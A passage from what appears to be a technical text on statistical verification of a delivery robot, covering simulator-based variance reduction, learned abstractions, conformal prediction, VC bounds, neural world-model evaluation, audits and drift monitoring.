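An engineer who can't collect 78 million moves for the delivery robot's table can still use her data for more than a separate count per property. She can correct a rough simulator with a few real runs, learn a smaller model, or use what different properties have in common.

### Correcting a simulator with real runs

Suppose the engineer has a simulator of the robot, perhaps a poor one. She doesn't know how far its answers are from the truth, but she can measure this. For each real run she makes a simulated run under the same conditions, such as the same load and the same number of people in the lift. Let Y be 1 if the property holds in the real run and 0 if not, and let Z be the same for the simulated run. She also makes a very large number of extra simulated runs, which give her the simulator's own probability θ. From n pairs she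 then calculates

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ (Yᵢ − βZᵢ) + βθ,

where β is a number she can choose. The average of βZ over the pairs is βθ, apart from chance, so the two terms with β cancel on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed β and any simulator. Statisticians call Z a control variate.

The choice of β affects only the variance. If σ_Y and σ_Z are the standard deviations of Y and Z, and ρ is the correlation between them,

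Var(p̂) = (σ_Y² − 2βρσ_Yσ_Z + β²σ_Z²) / n.

The variance is smallest at β = ρσ_Y/σ_Z, where it equals σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)/n. Plain counting has a variance of σ_Y²/n, so the number of real runs needed for the same variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², which is 19% at ρ = 0.9. With that correlation, a probability near 1/2 and an error of 0.01, the normal approximation gives 1,825 real runs instead of 9,604.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that with n real runs and a limit of k extra simulated runs, the factor is 1 − ρ²·k/(n + k). At ρ = 0.9, it is 0.60 with one extra simulated run per real run and 0.26 with ten.

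The same simulated runs and stored pairs can be used for every property, so a new property requires only a new β and a new calculation, with no further robot time. The number of pairs starts lower than in other tests but grows in the same way, with ln N if the properties share pairs and roughly in proportion to N if each gets fresh ones. If every property had ρ = 0.9 and the guarantee improved by the full factor, the crossover for fresh pairs would rise from 176 properties to about 790.

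A correlation of 0.9 is hard to reach when failures are rare. Suppose the battery runs out in 3% of real runs and 3% of simulated runs, and the simulator reproduces half of the real failures. The correlation is then only 0.48, which reduces the number of real runs needed by 23%. To reach 0.9, the simulator would have to reproduce about 90% of the real failures in the same runs where they occurred.

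For the delivery robot as described so far, even that is impossible. All its runs start in the same state, and a simulated run has its own random slips, so simulated and real outcomes are independent and their correlation is 0, even if the simulator's probabilities are perfect. The engineer gains something only if she can record conditions that differ between runs and affect the outcome, such as the load.

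For the same reason, a high correlation between average success rates is not the ρ in the formula. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.983 between the real success rates of six robot controllers and those predicted by a neural world model. That makes the world model useful for ranking controllers, but the correlation doesn't show whether the model can predict which runs of a given controller will fail.

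### What simulators have saved so far

Robot researchers need such savings. Most studies report success rates from about 20 to 40 trials (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*). *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, cites an example in which two controllers get 20 trials each. Even if their success rates differ by 18 percentage points, there is a more than 10% chance that the apparently worse controller is the better one.

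Badithela and colleagues correct a simulator using prediction-powered inference, a general method for combining a few reliable measurements with many easily obtained predictions. Their version sets β = 1, so it subtracts the simulated result in full. If Y and Z have the same variance, the resulting variance is 2(1 − ρ) times that of plain counting, which is lower only if ρ is above 1/2.

They tested two controllers for a robot arm on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and built a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. The first controller had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested how well it handled other objects. They scored it on each object from 0 to 1, averaging over five starting positions in reality and 100 in simulation. The correlation between the real and simulated scores was 0.72, helped by the averaging, which removes some of the randomness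 that keeps the correlation of single runs low. With 60 paired objects and 700 simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved just over 25% of the real trials.

The saving should have been about 48% according to the control-variate formula. The difference probably comes partly from setting β = 1 and partly from the stricter guarantee, which holds for any number of trials rather than only approximately for large numbers.

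For the second controller, they drew an object and one of four starting positions at random. The correlation was 0.59 and the saving about 20%. One position was difficult both in reality and in simulation. When they left it out, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the saving disappeared. So the simulator had mostly predicted that one position was hard. An engineer should measure the correlation on her own properties and conditions before counting on a saving.

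Simulators do much better when a recording determines most of what happens. Luo, Yang and colleagues studied a self-driving car whose simulator rebuilds the scene of each recorded drive. They estimated averages such as the distance to the nearest vehicle, and the correlations between simulated and real values were above 0.9. At intersections, 138 real drives and 781 extra simulated ones gave the same precision as 807 real drives alone would have.

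Their experiment with a four-legged robot was less successful. The correlation between real and simulated tracking errors was only 0.07. They used 50 of their 200 pairs to train a small neural network that predicts the real error from the simulated one and the commanded speed, which raised the correlation to 0.62. Luo and colleagues state that the same precision without a simulator would have taken 38% more real tests. They calculated this by comparing 200 tests with the 145 pairs that the formula requires, leaving out the 50 pairs used for training. Including those brings the total to 195, a saving of only five tests. The variances they report imply a gain of about 6%.

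Often there are no pairs, because nobody can set up the simulator to match the real scene exactly. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) replace the paired simulation with a learned prediction. In one experiment, a robot arm stacks blocks. They trained a network to predict success from a photograph of the blocks before the robot moves, first on 5,000 simulated attempts by a different controller and then on 100 real attempts. They also took 200 photographs of other arrangements without running the robot. The average prediction for these photographs serves as θ, and the real attempts are used to correct its bias. To avoid distorting the correction, they always predict an attempt's result with a network that was not trained on that result.

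Runs under an earlier controller can help to train the predictor, even though they can't show how often a new controller fails. In a driving experiment, Luo, Watson and colleagues had 200 measurements of the newest controller, 1,000 of each of five earlier versions, and 257 extra scenes. Their best result was a 38.4% reduction in variance, though the "real" outcomes came from a detailed simulator. The reduction wasn't larger because there were so few extra scenes. With their reported correlation of about 0.83, the formula gives a reduction of 39% for 257 extra scenes and 69% for an unlimited number.

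The weak point of control variates is the confidence interval. The usual formula estimates the variance from the same few pairs and assumes there are enough of them for a normal approximation. If the estimated variance is too low, the interval is too narrow. Badithela and colleagues tested this with two simulators, one of which stood in for reality, and found that adding simulated runs could make the intervals miss the true value more often. Their own method avoids this problem.

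### Betting with a simulator's help

A simulator can also help when the correlation is 0. In *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, Chen and Weng (2026) use one to place imaginary bets on real runs.

Suppose the engineer wants to test whether the battery runs out in 10% of runs. She starts with 1 unit of money, can't go into debt, and bets on each run before it happens, at odds that are fair if the probability is exactly 10%. If it is, then by Ville's inequality she has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, so she can rule out 10% if she reaches 20. She makes the same kind of bets against every other candidate probability, and the probabilities she has not ruled out form a 95% confidence interval. The interval stays valid however often she looks at it and whenever she stops.

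She uses the simulator only to choose her bets. If it gives a 3% probability that the battery dies, the best bet multiplies her money by 0.97/0.90 = 1.078 after a run in which the battery lasts, and by 0.03/0.10 = 0.3 after a run in which it dies. Wald's sequential test uses the same factors. If 3% is correct, she can rule out 10% after about 80 runs. For 100 properties she divides δ by 100, so she must reach 2,000 units instead of 20, which takes about 210 runs.

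If the simulator's probability is 20% and the truth is 3%, she bets in the wrong direction and steadily loses money. Her interval is then far too wide, because she can't rule out 10%, but its guarantee still holds. To limit this damage, Chen and Weng use several simulators and give more weight to those that agree better with the runs so far. They show their method only on synthetic examples. Their method extends *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026), which uses such bets to get a more accurate estimate but gives no confidence interval.

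The saving is also harder to predict than one given by the factor 1 − ρ². Without a simulator, the engineer can base her bets on the results so far, and after enough runs those bets are about as good as bets based on the simulator. The simulator therefore helps most when she can do only a few real runs.

### Models with fewer states

The engineer can also learn a smaller model instead of correcting one. If all her properties are about the battery, she might keep only its four levels and ignore the robot's position. With at most 3 possible next levels, the H² formula gives 12 million moves instead of 78 million, and the crossover with fresh runs falls from 176 properties to 35.

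The robot charges only at the depot, so what happens to a low battery depends on where the robot is. The four battery levels alone therefore don't have the Markov property, and collecting more data doesn't correct the resulting error.

Nouri, Raman and colleagues automate this kind of simplification in *Faster Statistical Model Checking by Means of Abstraction and Learning* (2014). They record a set of runs once. For each property, they delete from the recordings every fact the property doesn't mention, then learn a model from what is left by merging states whose futures look alike. A new property needs a new model but no new runs. They prove that the answer converges to the true probability as the data grow, if the property has a time limit or the learning program can handle states that look the same but behave differently. They give no error bound for a finite number of runs.

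In their first example, the deletion led to a wrong probability. In craps, a player rolls two dice until she wins or loses, and she eventually wins with probability 0.493. The property "the player eventually wins" mentions only winning, so lost and unfinished games look the same in the shortened recordings. From 5,000 games, the program learned a model in which every player keeps rolling until she wins, which made the probability of winning 1. When the recordings also showed losses, the estimate was 0.485. An engineer who uses this method should therefore keep the facts that show a run can no longer satisfy the property, even if the formula doesn't mention them.

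Their main test was Herman's protocol, in which computers in a ring pass tokens until only one token is left. With 19 computers, the system has 2¹⁹ states, and the learned model had 2. Finding the probability that the protocol finishes within 10 steps took 13 hours on the original system and gave 0.15. Learning the model took 83 seconds and checking it took less than a second, but the result was 0.19. For 7, 11 and 21 computers, the model's result was within 0.03 of the original system's.

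These times exaggerate the advantage of learning. The formula Nouri and colleagues used for counting requires about 212,000 runs, 8 times as many as Hoeffding's formula with the same ε and δ. They also learned the model from 10,000 recorded runs. If those runs were long enough, counting how many finished within 10 steps would have estimated the probability to within 0.014 with 95% confidence, which is better than the model's error of 0.04.

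The error comes from the two-state model itself. It has one state for "not finished" and one for "finished", so it assumes the same chance of finishing on every step. In the real protocol, this chance depends on how many tokens are left.

*Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) uses the property being checked to decide how much detail the model keeps. In one example, users of a network forward each other's messages to hide who sent them. The requirement is that the true sender is observed more than once with probability at most 0.2. The system logs 32 variables, but the first model records only whether the sender has been observed more than once, so a counter that goes 0, 1, 2, 2 becomes "no, no, yes, yes".

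A program learns a model from the shortened logs and checks the requirement against it. If the requirement fails in the model, the program uses a statistical test to check whether the real system behaves the same way. If so, the program reports a violation. Otherwise the model was too coarse, so a classifier looks for another fact that distinguishes the states the model wrongly combined, and the program learns a more detailed model. The program repeats these steps until it finds a violation that passes the test or the requirement holds in the model.

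When the program reports a violation, the chance of a false alarm is bounded. When it finds that the requirement holds, Wang and colleagues claim only that the real system meets the requirement if the model is correct, and they put "verify" in quotation marks in their title. An engineer who has to sign off a robot needs the stronger guarantee in this second case. She can get it by testing the requirement on a separate set of runs, but this takes as many runs as an ordinary test.

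Testing another property again takes no new runs, only another round of learning. But the program then chooses its model's states after looking at the data, and the bounds for the robot's table assume the states were fixed beforehand.

### Learning from nearby settings and formulas

When the engineer counts runs, she treats each probability as unrelated to the others, but a small change to the system usually changes the probability only slightly. Suppose the wheels slip on the ramp with an unknown probability θ between 0.01 and 0.10. The probability of each 10-move run is a product of table entries, so the probability that the battery runs out is a polynomial in θ and changes continuously with it.

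Smoothed model checking learns the probability that a formula holds as a function of the system's parameters, instead of estimating it separately at each parameter value. Bortolussi, Milios and Sanguinetti explain in *Machine Learning Methods in Statistical Model Checking and System Design* that this function is smooth for a large class of continuous-time systems. They therefore simulate a few runs at each of several parameter values and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model for unknown smooth functions that also gives the uncertainty at every point.

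Suppose the probability is a linear function of θ, and the engineer makes 1,000 runs at each of 10 evenly spaced values. If all the runs have about the same variance, the fitted line is as accurate in the middle of the range as 10,000 runs at that one value would be, and as accurate at each end as about 2,900 runs there. Fitting a more flexible curve saves fewer runs. With either fit, she can also estimate the probability at values of θ where she made no runs.

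This method checks one property across many versions of the system, while a learned table can be used to check many properties of one version. *Bayesian Statistical Parametric Verification and Synthesis by Machine Learning* (Bortolussi, Sanguinetti and Silvetti, 2018) extends the method to parameters of the property, such as a time limit, but each kind of formula still needs a separate curve. The uncertainty bands are only as reliable as the assumption about how quickly the curve can bend, so they don't provide an ε and δ guarantee.

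A program that moves between formulas of different kinds needs a way to measure how similar they are. Signal temporal logic, a language for properties of measured quantities such as speed or voltage, provides one. A formula in this logic gives each run a score as well as a yes or no. The sign of the score shows whether the run satisfies the formula, and the size shows how much the run would have to change to reverse the answer. For the formula "the robot always stays more than 0.5 meters from the wall", a run in which the robot's closest distance to the wall is 0.8 meters scores 0.3.

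In 2022, Bortolussi, Gallo, Křetínský and Nenzi proposed a kernel, or similarity function, built from these scores. To compare two formulas, the program takes a large set of reference runs, multiplies the two scores on each run and averages the products. Formulas that tend to score high on the same runs count as similar, even if they are written differently. The program can then predict the probability of a new formula from the known probabilities of similar ones, without checking any runs of the system.

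The guarantee for such a predictor limits only its average error over formulas drawn at random from the same source as its training formulas. It doesn't limit the error for a particular formula, such as a regulator's new rule, which is not a random draw. The engineer also rarely needs the prediction. If she has stored her runs, she can check the new formula on them directly, which uses more information than predicting from a few earlier answers. The method is mainly useful for saving computing time, or when someone has kept the old results but not the runs.

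Sometimes logic alone is enough to bound a property's probability. If the battery runs out within 9 moves with probability 0.025 and within 11 moves with probability 0.035, then the probability that it runs out within 10 moves must lie between those values. Unlike a prediction based on similarity, this bound can be wrong only if the known probabilities are wrong.

### One prediction region for many properties

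An engineer may want to bound what happens in the robot's next run instead of estimating a probability over all runs. Suppose a program predicts the robot's path through the building. For each of 99 stored runs, the engineer records the largest distance between the predicted and real paths. Let r be the 95th smallest of these distances. A tube of radius r around the next predicted path contains the whole real path with probability at least 95%.

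The proof requires only that the new run comes from the same source as the stored ones and that she trained the predictor on other data. If no distances are tied, the new run's largest distance is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and it is at most r in 95 of them. This method, called conformal prediction, works for any predictor, though a bad one makes the tube wide.

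The engineer can use the same tube to check every property of the path. If all paths inside it stay away from the wall, reach the door and avoid the lift, she can assert all three with a 5% chance that any of them is wrong. She doesn't have to divide δ by N, because all the conclusions are correct whenever the path stays inside the tube. Lindemann and colleagues, who applied conformal prediction to signal temporal logic in 2023, call this the indirect method.

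The direct method uses the score of one property instead of the whole path. For the distance to the wall, only errors toward the wall matter. Suppose the robot often strays 0.3 meters from its predicted path along the corridor, but rarely more than 0.1 meters toward the wall. If the predicted path stays 0.4 meters from the wall, the tube guarantees a distance of only 0.1 meters because it allows for a 0.3-meter error in every direction, while the direct method guarantees 0.3 meters.

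But the direct method needs a new calculation for every property, and a joint guarantee requires dividing δ among the properties. A test at level δ needs at least 1/δ − 1 stored runs, or no distance in the ranking is large enough. At an overall δ of 0.05, that is 19 runs for one property and 1,999 for 100 properties, since each of the 100 is tested at 0.0005. The direct method is usually better for a few important properties, and the tube for a long list.

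Neither method gives the uniform guarantee that the engineer gets from the table. The 95% is an average over both the stored runs and the new run, so an unlucky set of stored runs can give a tube that contains only 90% of later paths. And if some paths in the tube satisfy a property and others don't, she learns nothing about that property.

### Infinite families of simple properties

The union bound doesn't work for an infinite list of properties, but some infinite lists are simple enough that a finite number of shared runs can cover them. By the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, 18,445 shared runs are again enough for all properties of the form "the robot uses more than c watt-hours", where c can be any number.

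Now add a second threshold: "the robot uses more than c watt-hours and travels more than d meters". Imagine cutting the range of energy use at points that divide the robot's runs into 4,000 equally likely groups, and doing the same for distance. This is possible if both quantities vary continuously. Each property in the family then lies between two properties with thresholds on this grid, whose probabilities differ by at most 2/4,000 = 0.0005. If the counts for all grid properties are within 0.0095 of the truth, the counts for the whole family are within 0.01. The grid has 4,001² properties, so the union bound gives

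n = ln(2 · 4,001² / 0.05) / (2 · 0.0095²) ≈ 112,000.

Only the proof uses the cuts, so the engineer doesn't need to know where they are. With 112,000 shared runs, about 6 times as many as for one property, she can answer every question in the family. She can add further thresholds without more runs, and she can choose c and d after looking at the data.

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension extends this idea to other families. It is the largest number of runs from which the family can pick out every possible subset. With one threshold it is 1, because any threshold that selects the run with the lower energy use out of two also selects the other. With two thresholds it is 2, because among any three runs, a property that selects both the run with the lowest energy use and the run with the shortest distance also selects the rest.

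For a family with VC dimension v, the number of runs needed is proportional to (v + ln(1/δ))/ε², so v takes the place of ln N. The general theorem can call for far more runs than necessary. With the constants in Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1971 inequality, it requires about 2.8 million runs for the two-threshold family, 25 times as many as the grid argument.

A family of properties can have a single parameter and still have infinite VC dimension. One example is the family "the k-th binary digit of the energy use is 1", for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For any n, there are n possible energy values such that every subset of them is picked out by one of these properties. No finite number of runs therefore guarantees an accurate count for every k at once under every possible distribution of energy use.

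The family of all properties of a 10-move run is finite, but if each state has 3 possible next states, the family's VC dimension is 59,049, the number of possible runs. For a family this rich, learning the table takes fewer moves than counting how often each property holds in a shared set of runs.

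## How a learned model goes wrong and how to detect it

The guarantees for the delivery robot's table assume that the state includes everything that affects the next move, and that the robot doesn't change. The failure chance δ covers only unlucky samples. If either assumption is false, the table can be wrong with probability 1, and more data only brings it closer to the wrong numbers.

### A parcel that nobody recorded

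Suppose the robot carries a heavy parcel in half of its runs, chosen at random, and the state doesn't include the load. In every run it tries to cross the ramp three times. On each attempt, it slips back with probability 0.4 if it is carrying a heavy parcel and never slips otherwise. The example ignores battery levels.

The robot slips on 20% of all attempts, so the table's slip probability converges to 0.2, and the model treats the three attempts as independent. But a slip shows that the parcel is heavy, so the robot slips on the next attempt with probability 0.4. After a successful first attempt, the probability that the parcel is heavy is 0.375, and the robot slips on the next attempt with probability 0.15.

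| Slips in three attempts | True probability | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.608 | 0.512 |
| 1 | 0.216 | 0.384 |
| 2 | 0.144 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.008 |

If three slips in one run damage the motor, the model understates the risk of damage by a factor of four, however many runs the engineer records. She can still estimate the probability of three slips by counting the runs in which they occur. By Hoeffding's formula, 18,445 runs are enough to estimate it to within 0.01, and she doesn't have to know that there are parcels. The estimate is valid only for the tested controller and the same mix of parcels. The runs must also be independent, so if the robot carries one parcel all day, she needs runs from many days.

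The error is easy to miss because the model gives the right slip rate for each attempt and the right average number of slips, 0.6. To find it, the engineer has to compare attempts with different histories. In 200 runs, she can expect about 40 first attempts to slip and 160 to succeed. The second attempt should slip after about 16 of the 40 slips (40%) and 24 of the 160 successes (15%). That difference is 3.5 standard errors, so 200 runs are usually enough to show that the Markov property fails. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) treats this as a formal testing problem. Such a comparison can only reveal dependence on something that was recorded.

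The best repair is to record the load, which gives the ramp two rows. Adding "has already slipped" to the state is not enough, because the slip probability also falls with each successful attempt, from 0.2 to 0.15 and then to 0.106.

A missing state variable can cause even larger errors when the controller changes. Suppose the building's staff always sent heavy parcels by the lift. The recordings then contain no slips on the ramp, and the table gives a slip probability of 0. A new controller that sends every parcel over the ramp would slip on 20% of its attempts. The guarantee for all controllers doesn't apply because the staff chose the route based on weight, which the state leaves out.

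### Worn wheels

One robot needs about 30 years to make the 78 million moves for the table, and its wheels will wear out long before then. The table then describes an average over old and new wheels, which may not match the robot at any time. Testing 100 properties on shared runs takes 58 days, so the robot has less time to change, although the counts from these runs also go out of date afterward.

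With 100 robots, the engineer can collect the data for the table in less than four months. But the robots may differ, and if the state doesn't include which robot made a run, worn wheels on some of them have the same effect as the heavy parcels. Needing a lot of data therefore makes the model's assumptions harder to satisfy, as well as requiring more time or more robots.

### One wrong row, many wrong answers

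All of a model's answers come from the same rows, so one bad row can make hundreds of answers wrong. In the parcel example, the model's probability is too high for one slip and too low for none, two or three. Separate tests have independent sampling errors if each uses fresh runs. If they share runs, a sample with too few heavy parcels distorts many counts together. More runs reduce that error, but they don't reduce an error caused by a missing state variable.

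Whether shared errors matter for a safety decision depends on how the decision combines the answers. If any single bad property can cause an accident, shared errors are no worse than independent ones, and for the same chance of error per property, they make it less likely that at least one answer is wrong.

Shared errors are dangerous when the owner relies on several safeguards. Suppose an accident can happen only if a battery alarm, an automatic return to the depot and an emergency stop all fail, and each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad safeguard. If all three are bad and each test uses fresh runs, the chance that all three pass is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If the model has a 1 in 20 chance of leaving out a condition that disables all three, it has the same chance of making the owner miss all three flaws. When the tests share the same runs, the chance that all three pass can also be as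 high as 1 in 20, but if passing requires 300 runs without a failure, raising that to 600 lowers the chance to about 1 in 400.

Tests that use fresh runs can still share an error, for example if the engineer makes all the runs on a dry ramp or with the same faulty sensor.

### Searching for a controller in a wrong model

Suppose 1,000 controllers each let the battery run out in 5% of runs, and the model's errors for them are independent, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The controller that looks best in the model will seem to fail in about 1.8% of runs. Searching through more controllers makes this underestimate larger, because the search selects for favorable errors as well as for good controllers. In the staff example, a search for the controller with the fewest slips would choose one that sends every parcel over the ramp, where the table is most wrong.

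*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies this problem for systems with finitely many states and actions. It calls a model exploitable if one controller scores strictly higher than another in the model but strictly lower in reality. Suppose the available controllers can choose actions at random and include all small variations of at least one controller. Then, unless the model gives them all the same score, it either ranks them exactly as they rank in reality or is exploitable. The result also holds when only nearly optimal controllers are considered.

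The paper acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter in practice, and it bounds their size. For a property of a 10-move run, if every probability in the model is within ε of the truth, one controller cannot lead by more than ε in the model while the other leads by more than ε in reality. Such a reversal would require the model's errors for the two controllers to add up to more than 2ε, but they add up to at most 2ε. The paper's bound is looser because it allows a reward of up to 1 on every move. At an effective length of 10 moves, the largest reversal it allows grows as 100 times the largest error in any one row, compared with 10 times for a property that earns at most 1 in total.

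A uniform guarantee over all controllers makes the search safe to within ε, as long as its assumptions hold. Neural networks trained to predict video have no such guarantee. In robotics, *WoVR* (2026) describes how errors build up early in a long generated run until the video shows a success that would be a failure in reality. Training then pushes the controller toward these false successes. In an example from *WMPO* (2025), a real robot tried to fit a square piece onto a stick, and the piece got stuck. The model's prediction was accurate until the final frame but missed the failure. *WMPO* reports that such misses are relatively rare on its validation set. They could become more common during training, which favors whatever the model scores as a success.

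The engineer should therefore test the final controller on new real runs. Because she is testing only one controller, chosen before the runs, an ordinary test is enough.

### Neural world models against real trials

Companies that build robots and self-driving cars now test controllers in neural world models. A network generates the video that the cameras would record after each action, the controller reacts to that video, and a person or another AI model judges whether the task succeeded. There are too many possible images to list as states, so the sampling bounds for tables don't apply, and evidence that the model is accurate has to come from comparisons with real trials.

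Google DeepMind made one of the largest such comparisons, in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). It covers eight controllers for a two-armed robot, five tasks and more than 1,600 real trials. On 80 combinations of scene and instruction, the model ranked the controllers accurately. Its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low. For one controller, the researchers also changed the background, added toys as distractions or replaced the object to be handled. The model correctly ranked these changes by difficulty, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates.

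The generated runs lasted only 8 seconds, people had to score them, and objects sometimes appeared out of nowhere. There were also too few real trials to check small failure rates, because by Hoeffding's inequality, 80 trials determine a success rate only to within about 0.15.

The study also used the model to search for dangerous behavior. In one generated scene, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors, and it did the same with real props. The search doesn't depend on accurate probabilities, because a real trial can confirm each discovery. However, finding nothing is only weak evidence that the robot is safe.

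A learned world model can overestimate success as well as underestimate it, though underestimating might seem the safer error. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, compared a neural world model with LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator that stood in for reality. They tested a controller that had supplied some of the model's training data, then added random noise to its actions.

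| Controller | Tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Spatial | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Original | Object | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Original | Goal | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Original | Long | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Noise 0.1 | All | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Noise 0.2 | All | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Noise 0.5 | All | 0.00 | 0.12 |

Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the model preserves rankings. It does within the first four rows and within the last three, but not across the two groups. Averaged over the four kinds of task, the original controller succeeds 67% of the time in LIBERO and 42% of the time in the model. The version with the least added noise succeeds 9% of the time in LIBERO but 50% of the time in the model, where it ranks above the original. The margins of error are large enough that this reversal could be chance, but a true difference of almost 60 percentage points doesn't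 show up in the model.

*WorldGym*, the later version of this work by Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, uses real robots as the reference and reports that success rates in the model "highly correlate" with real ones. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with real evaluations, and *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 for three controllers on four tasks. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* reports 0.983, but its test was easier because the researchers fed the model each controller's recorded actions, so the controllers never had to react to the model's mistakes.

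None of these correlations shows that the failure rates are right. A model that halved every success rate would still rank the controllers perfectly, with a correlation of 1, but a controller that succeeds 98% of the time would appear to fail in 51% of its runs. Runway's *accelerating robot policy evaluation*, which reports a correlation of 0.986, states that it tests ranking and not absolute success rates. The correlation also depends on which controllers the researchers compare. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a model tuned on familiar controllers may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the model.

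Whether a model reproduces failures matters more for safety. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this for seven world models, mostly using conventional simulators as the reference. On a set of two-armed tasks, it measured how often each controller failed because it planned the wrong step and how often because it carried out a step badly. The models' frequencies were off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. When a small change in a scene, such as moving a basket, lowered a controller's success rate, the models understated the drop in 95.2% of the tested cases. Even the model that best tracked overall success rates was poor at predicting at which stage of the task different controllers fail.

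*DreamTrue* (2026) finds a similar bias, again with a simulator as the reference. Its baseline models often showed a completed task after a failed grasp, especially for controllers that rarely succeed. The success rates they estimated were off by 12.92 percentage points on average, and *DreamTrue*'s own model reduced that error to 7.08 points. This is about seven times the error that the delivery robot's owner allows, which is 0.01, or 1 percentage point.

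Less evidence is available for self-driving cars. Waymo (2026) announced a world model that generates camera images and lidar data (distance measurements from a car's laser scanner). Its engineers can use it to simulate a tornado or an elephant on the road. The announcement contains no comparison between simulated and real outcomes. Such a comparison would be very hard to make for events this rare, which are also the events for which the company most needs a simulator.

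*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) checks a driving model against recordings. When the model redrew real camera images, the car's planned position 4 seconds ahead moved by a median of 0.15 meters, and the decision to go or stop stayed the same for 99.0% of the images. This tests image quality, not whether the model predicts traffic correctly, because the other road users in these simulations repeat their recorded movements. According to *WM-Cov* (2026), most of the literature on driving world models judges them by qualities such as realism, coherence and controllability.

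Neither the Veo study, the first paper by Quevedo and colleagues, nor Waymo's announcement claims a uniform guarantee. High correlations justify using these models to choose which controllers to test on real robots, but not to certify a failure rate of 1%.

### Auditing a model with fresh runs

An engineer can check any model, neural or not, without testing all its answers. She lists a pool of properties, draws some at random and compares the model's answers with counts from fresh real runs. The model gets a property wrong if the probability it gives is off by more than a tolerance she fixed beforehand. If it gets more than 5% of the pool wrong, the chance that 60 random draws include none of those properties is below 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. So if all 60 pass, she can say with 95% confidence that the model gets at most about 5% of the pool wrong.

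This assumes that the tests themselves are reliable. If each one has a 20% chance of passing a bad property, 60 passes give only 91% confidence, and she needs 74 to reach 95%. She can account for the tests' errors by drawing 72 properties, which leaves a 2.5% chance of missing all the bad ones, and allowing another 2.5% chance that any count is off by more than 0.01. Estimating all 72 this accurately takes 43,294 shared runs. If the counts are within 0.01 and she passes a property only when the model and the count differ by at most 0.02, every answer off by more than 0.03 fails.

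The audit saves little when properties can share runs, because testing all 2,000 properties in a pool takes only 56,449 shared runs and gives the engineer an estimate for each one. The audit is useful when each property needs its own runs, for example when the pool consists of 1,000 controllers with one property each. Auditing 72 of them takes 31 million moves, compared with 530 million for testing them all. The audit adds less than a tenth to the 367 million moves needed to learn the 80-row table.

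She should also decide in advance what to do about a failure. With 93 draws, she can tolerate one bad property and still claim that at most 5% of the pool is bad, assuming no test errors. If she repairs the model after a failed audit, she needs new draws and new runs, because she has used the old ones to change the model.

The result depends on which properties are in the pool. In the parcel example, the table would always pass if the pool held only properties about single moves, because it gives the right slip rate for every attempt. The pool has to include properties that span several moves, and the properties the owner cares about most should have their own pool.

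Even a good audit result shows only that most of the model's answers are accurate. If the model is badly wrong about one of 1,000 controllers, testing 72 at random has a 7.2% chance of finding the error, and a 95% chance would require testing 950. A search for the best controller doesn't choose at random, and it may pick the one with the largest error. The audit can't replace a direct test of the controller that the owner will use, or of a property whose failure could kill someone.

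### When to relearn

Between audits, the engineer can watch for drift while the robot works. Suppose the table gives a slip probability of 2%, and she wants to know if it rises to 4%. She can apply Wald's test to the moves on the ramp. Her running number then doubles after each slip and shrinks slightly after each move without one. Whenever it falls below 1, she sets it back to 1. If she raises an alarm when the number reaches 100,000, false alarms are on average at least 100,000 ramp moves apart, and a doubling of the slip probability triggers the alarm after fewer than 1,600 ramp moves on average. Factories use this method, called CUSUM, to monitor production.

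Other signs also call for new data or a new model:

- The robot makes a move that the table rules out. One such move is enough, because every answer of "impossible" that relied on this row is now in doubt.
- The frequency of the next move depends on what happened earlier in the run. The engineer then has to add something to the state, since more data for the old table won't help.
- A controller fails more often than the model predicts. If the model gives a failure probability of 1%, five or more failures in the first 100 real runs have a chance of only about 0.3%.
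- A new controller spends much of its time in states with few recorded moves. She needs more data for those rows before she relies on the model's answers.
- Someone replaces the wheels, resurfaces the ramp or updates the robot's software. She should relearn the affected rows without waiting for an alarm.
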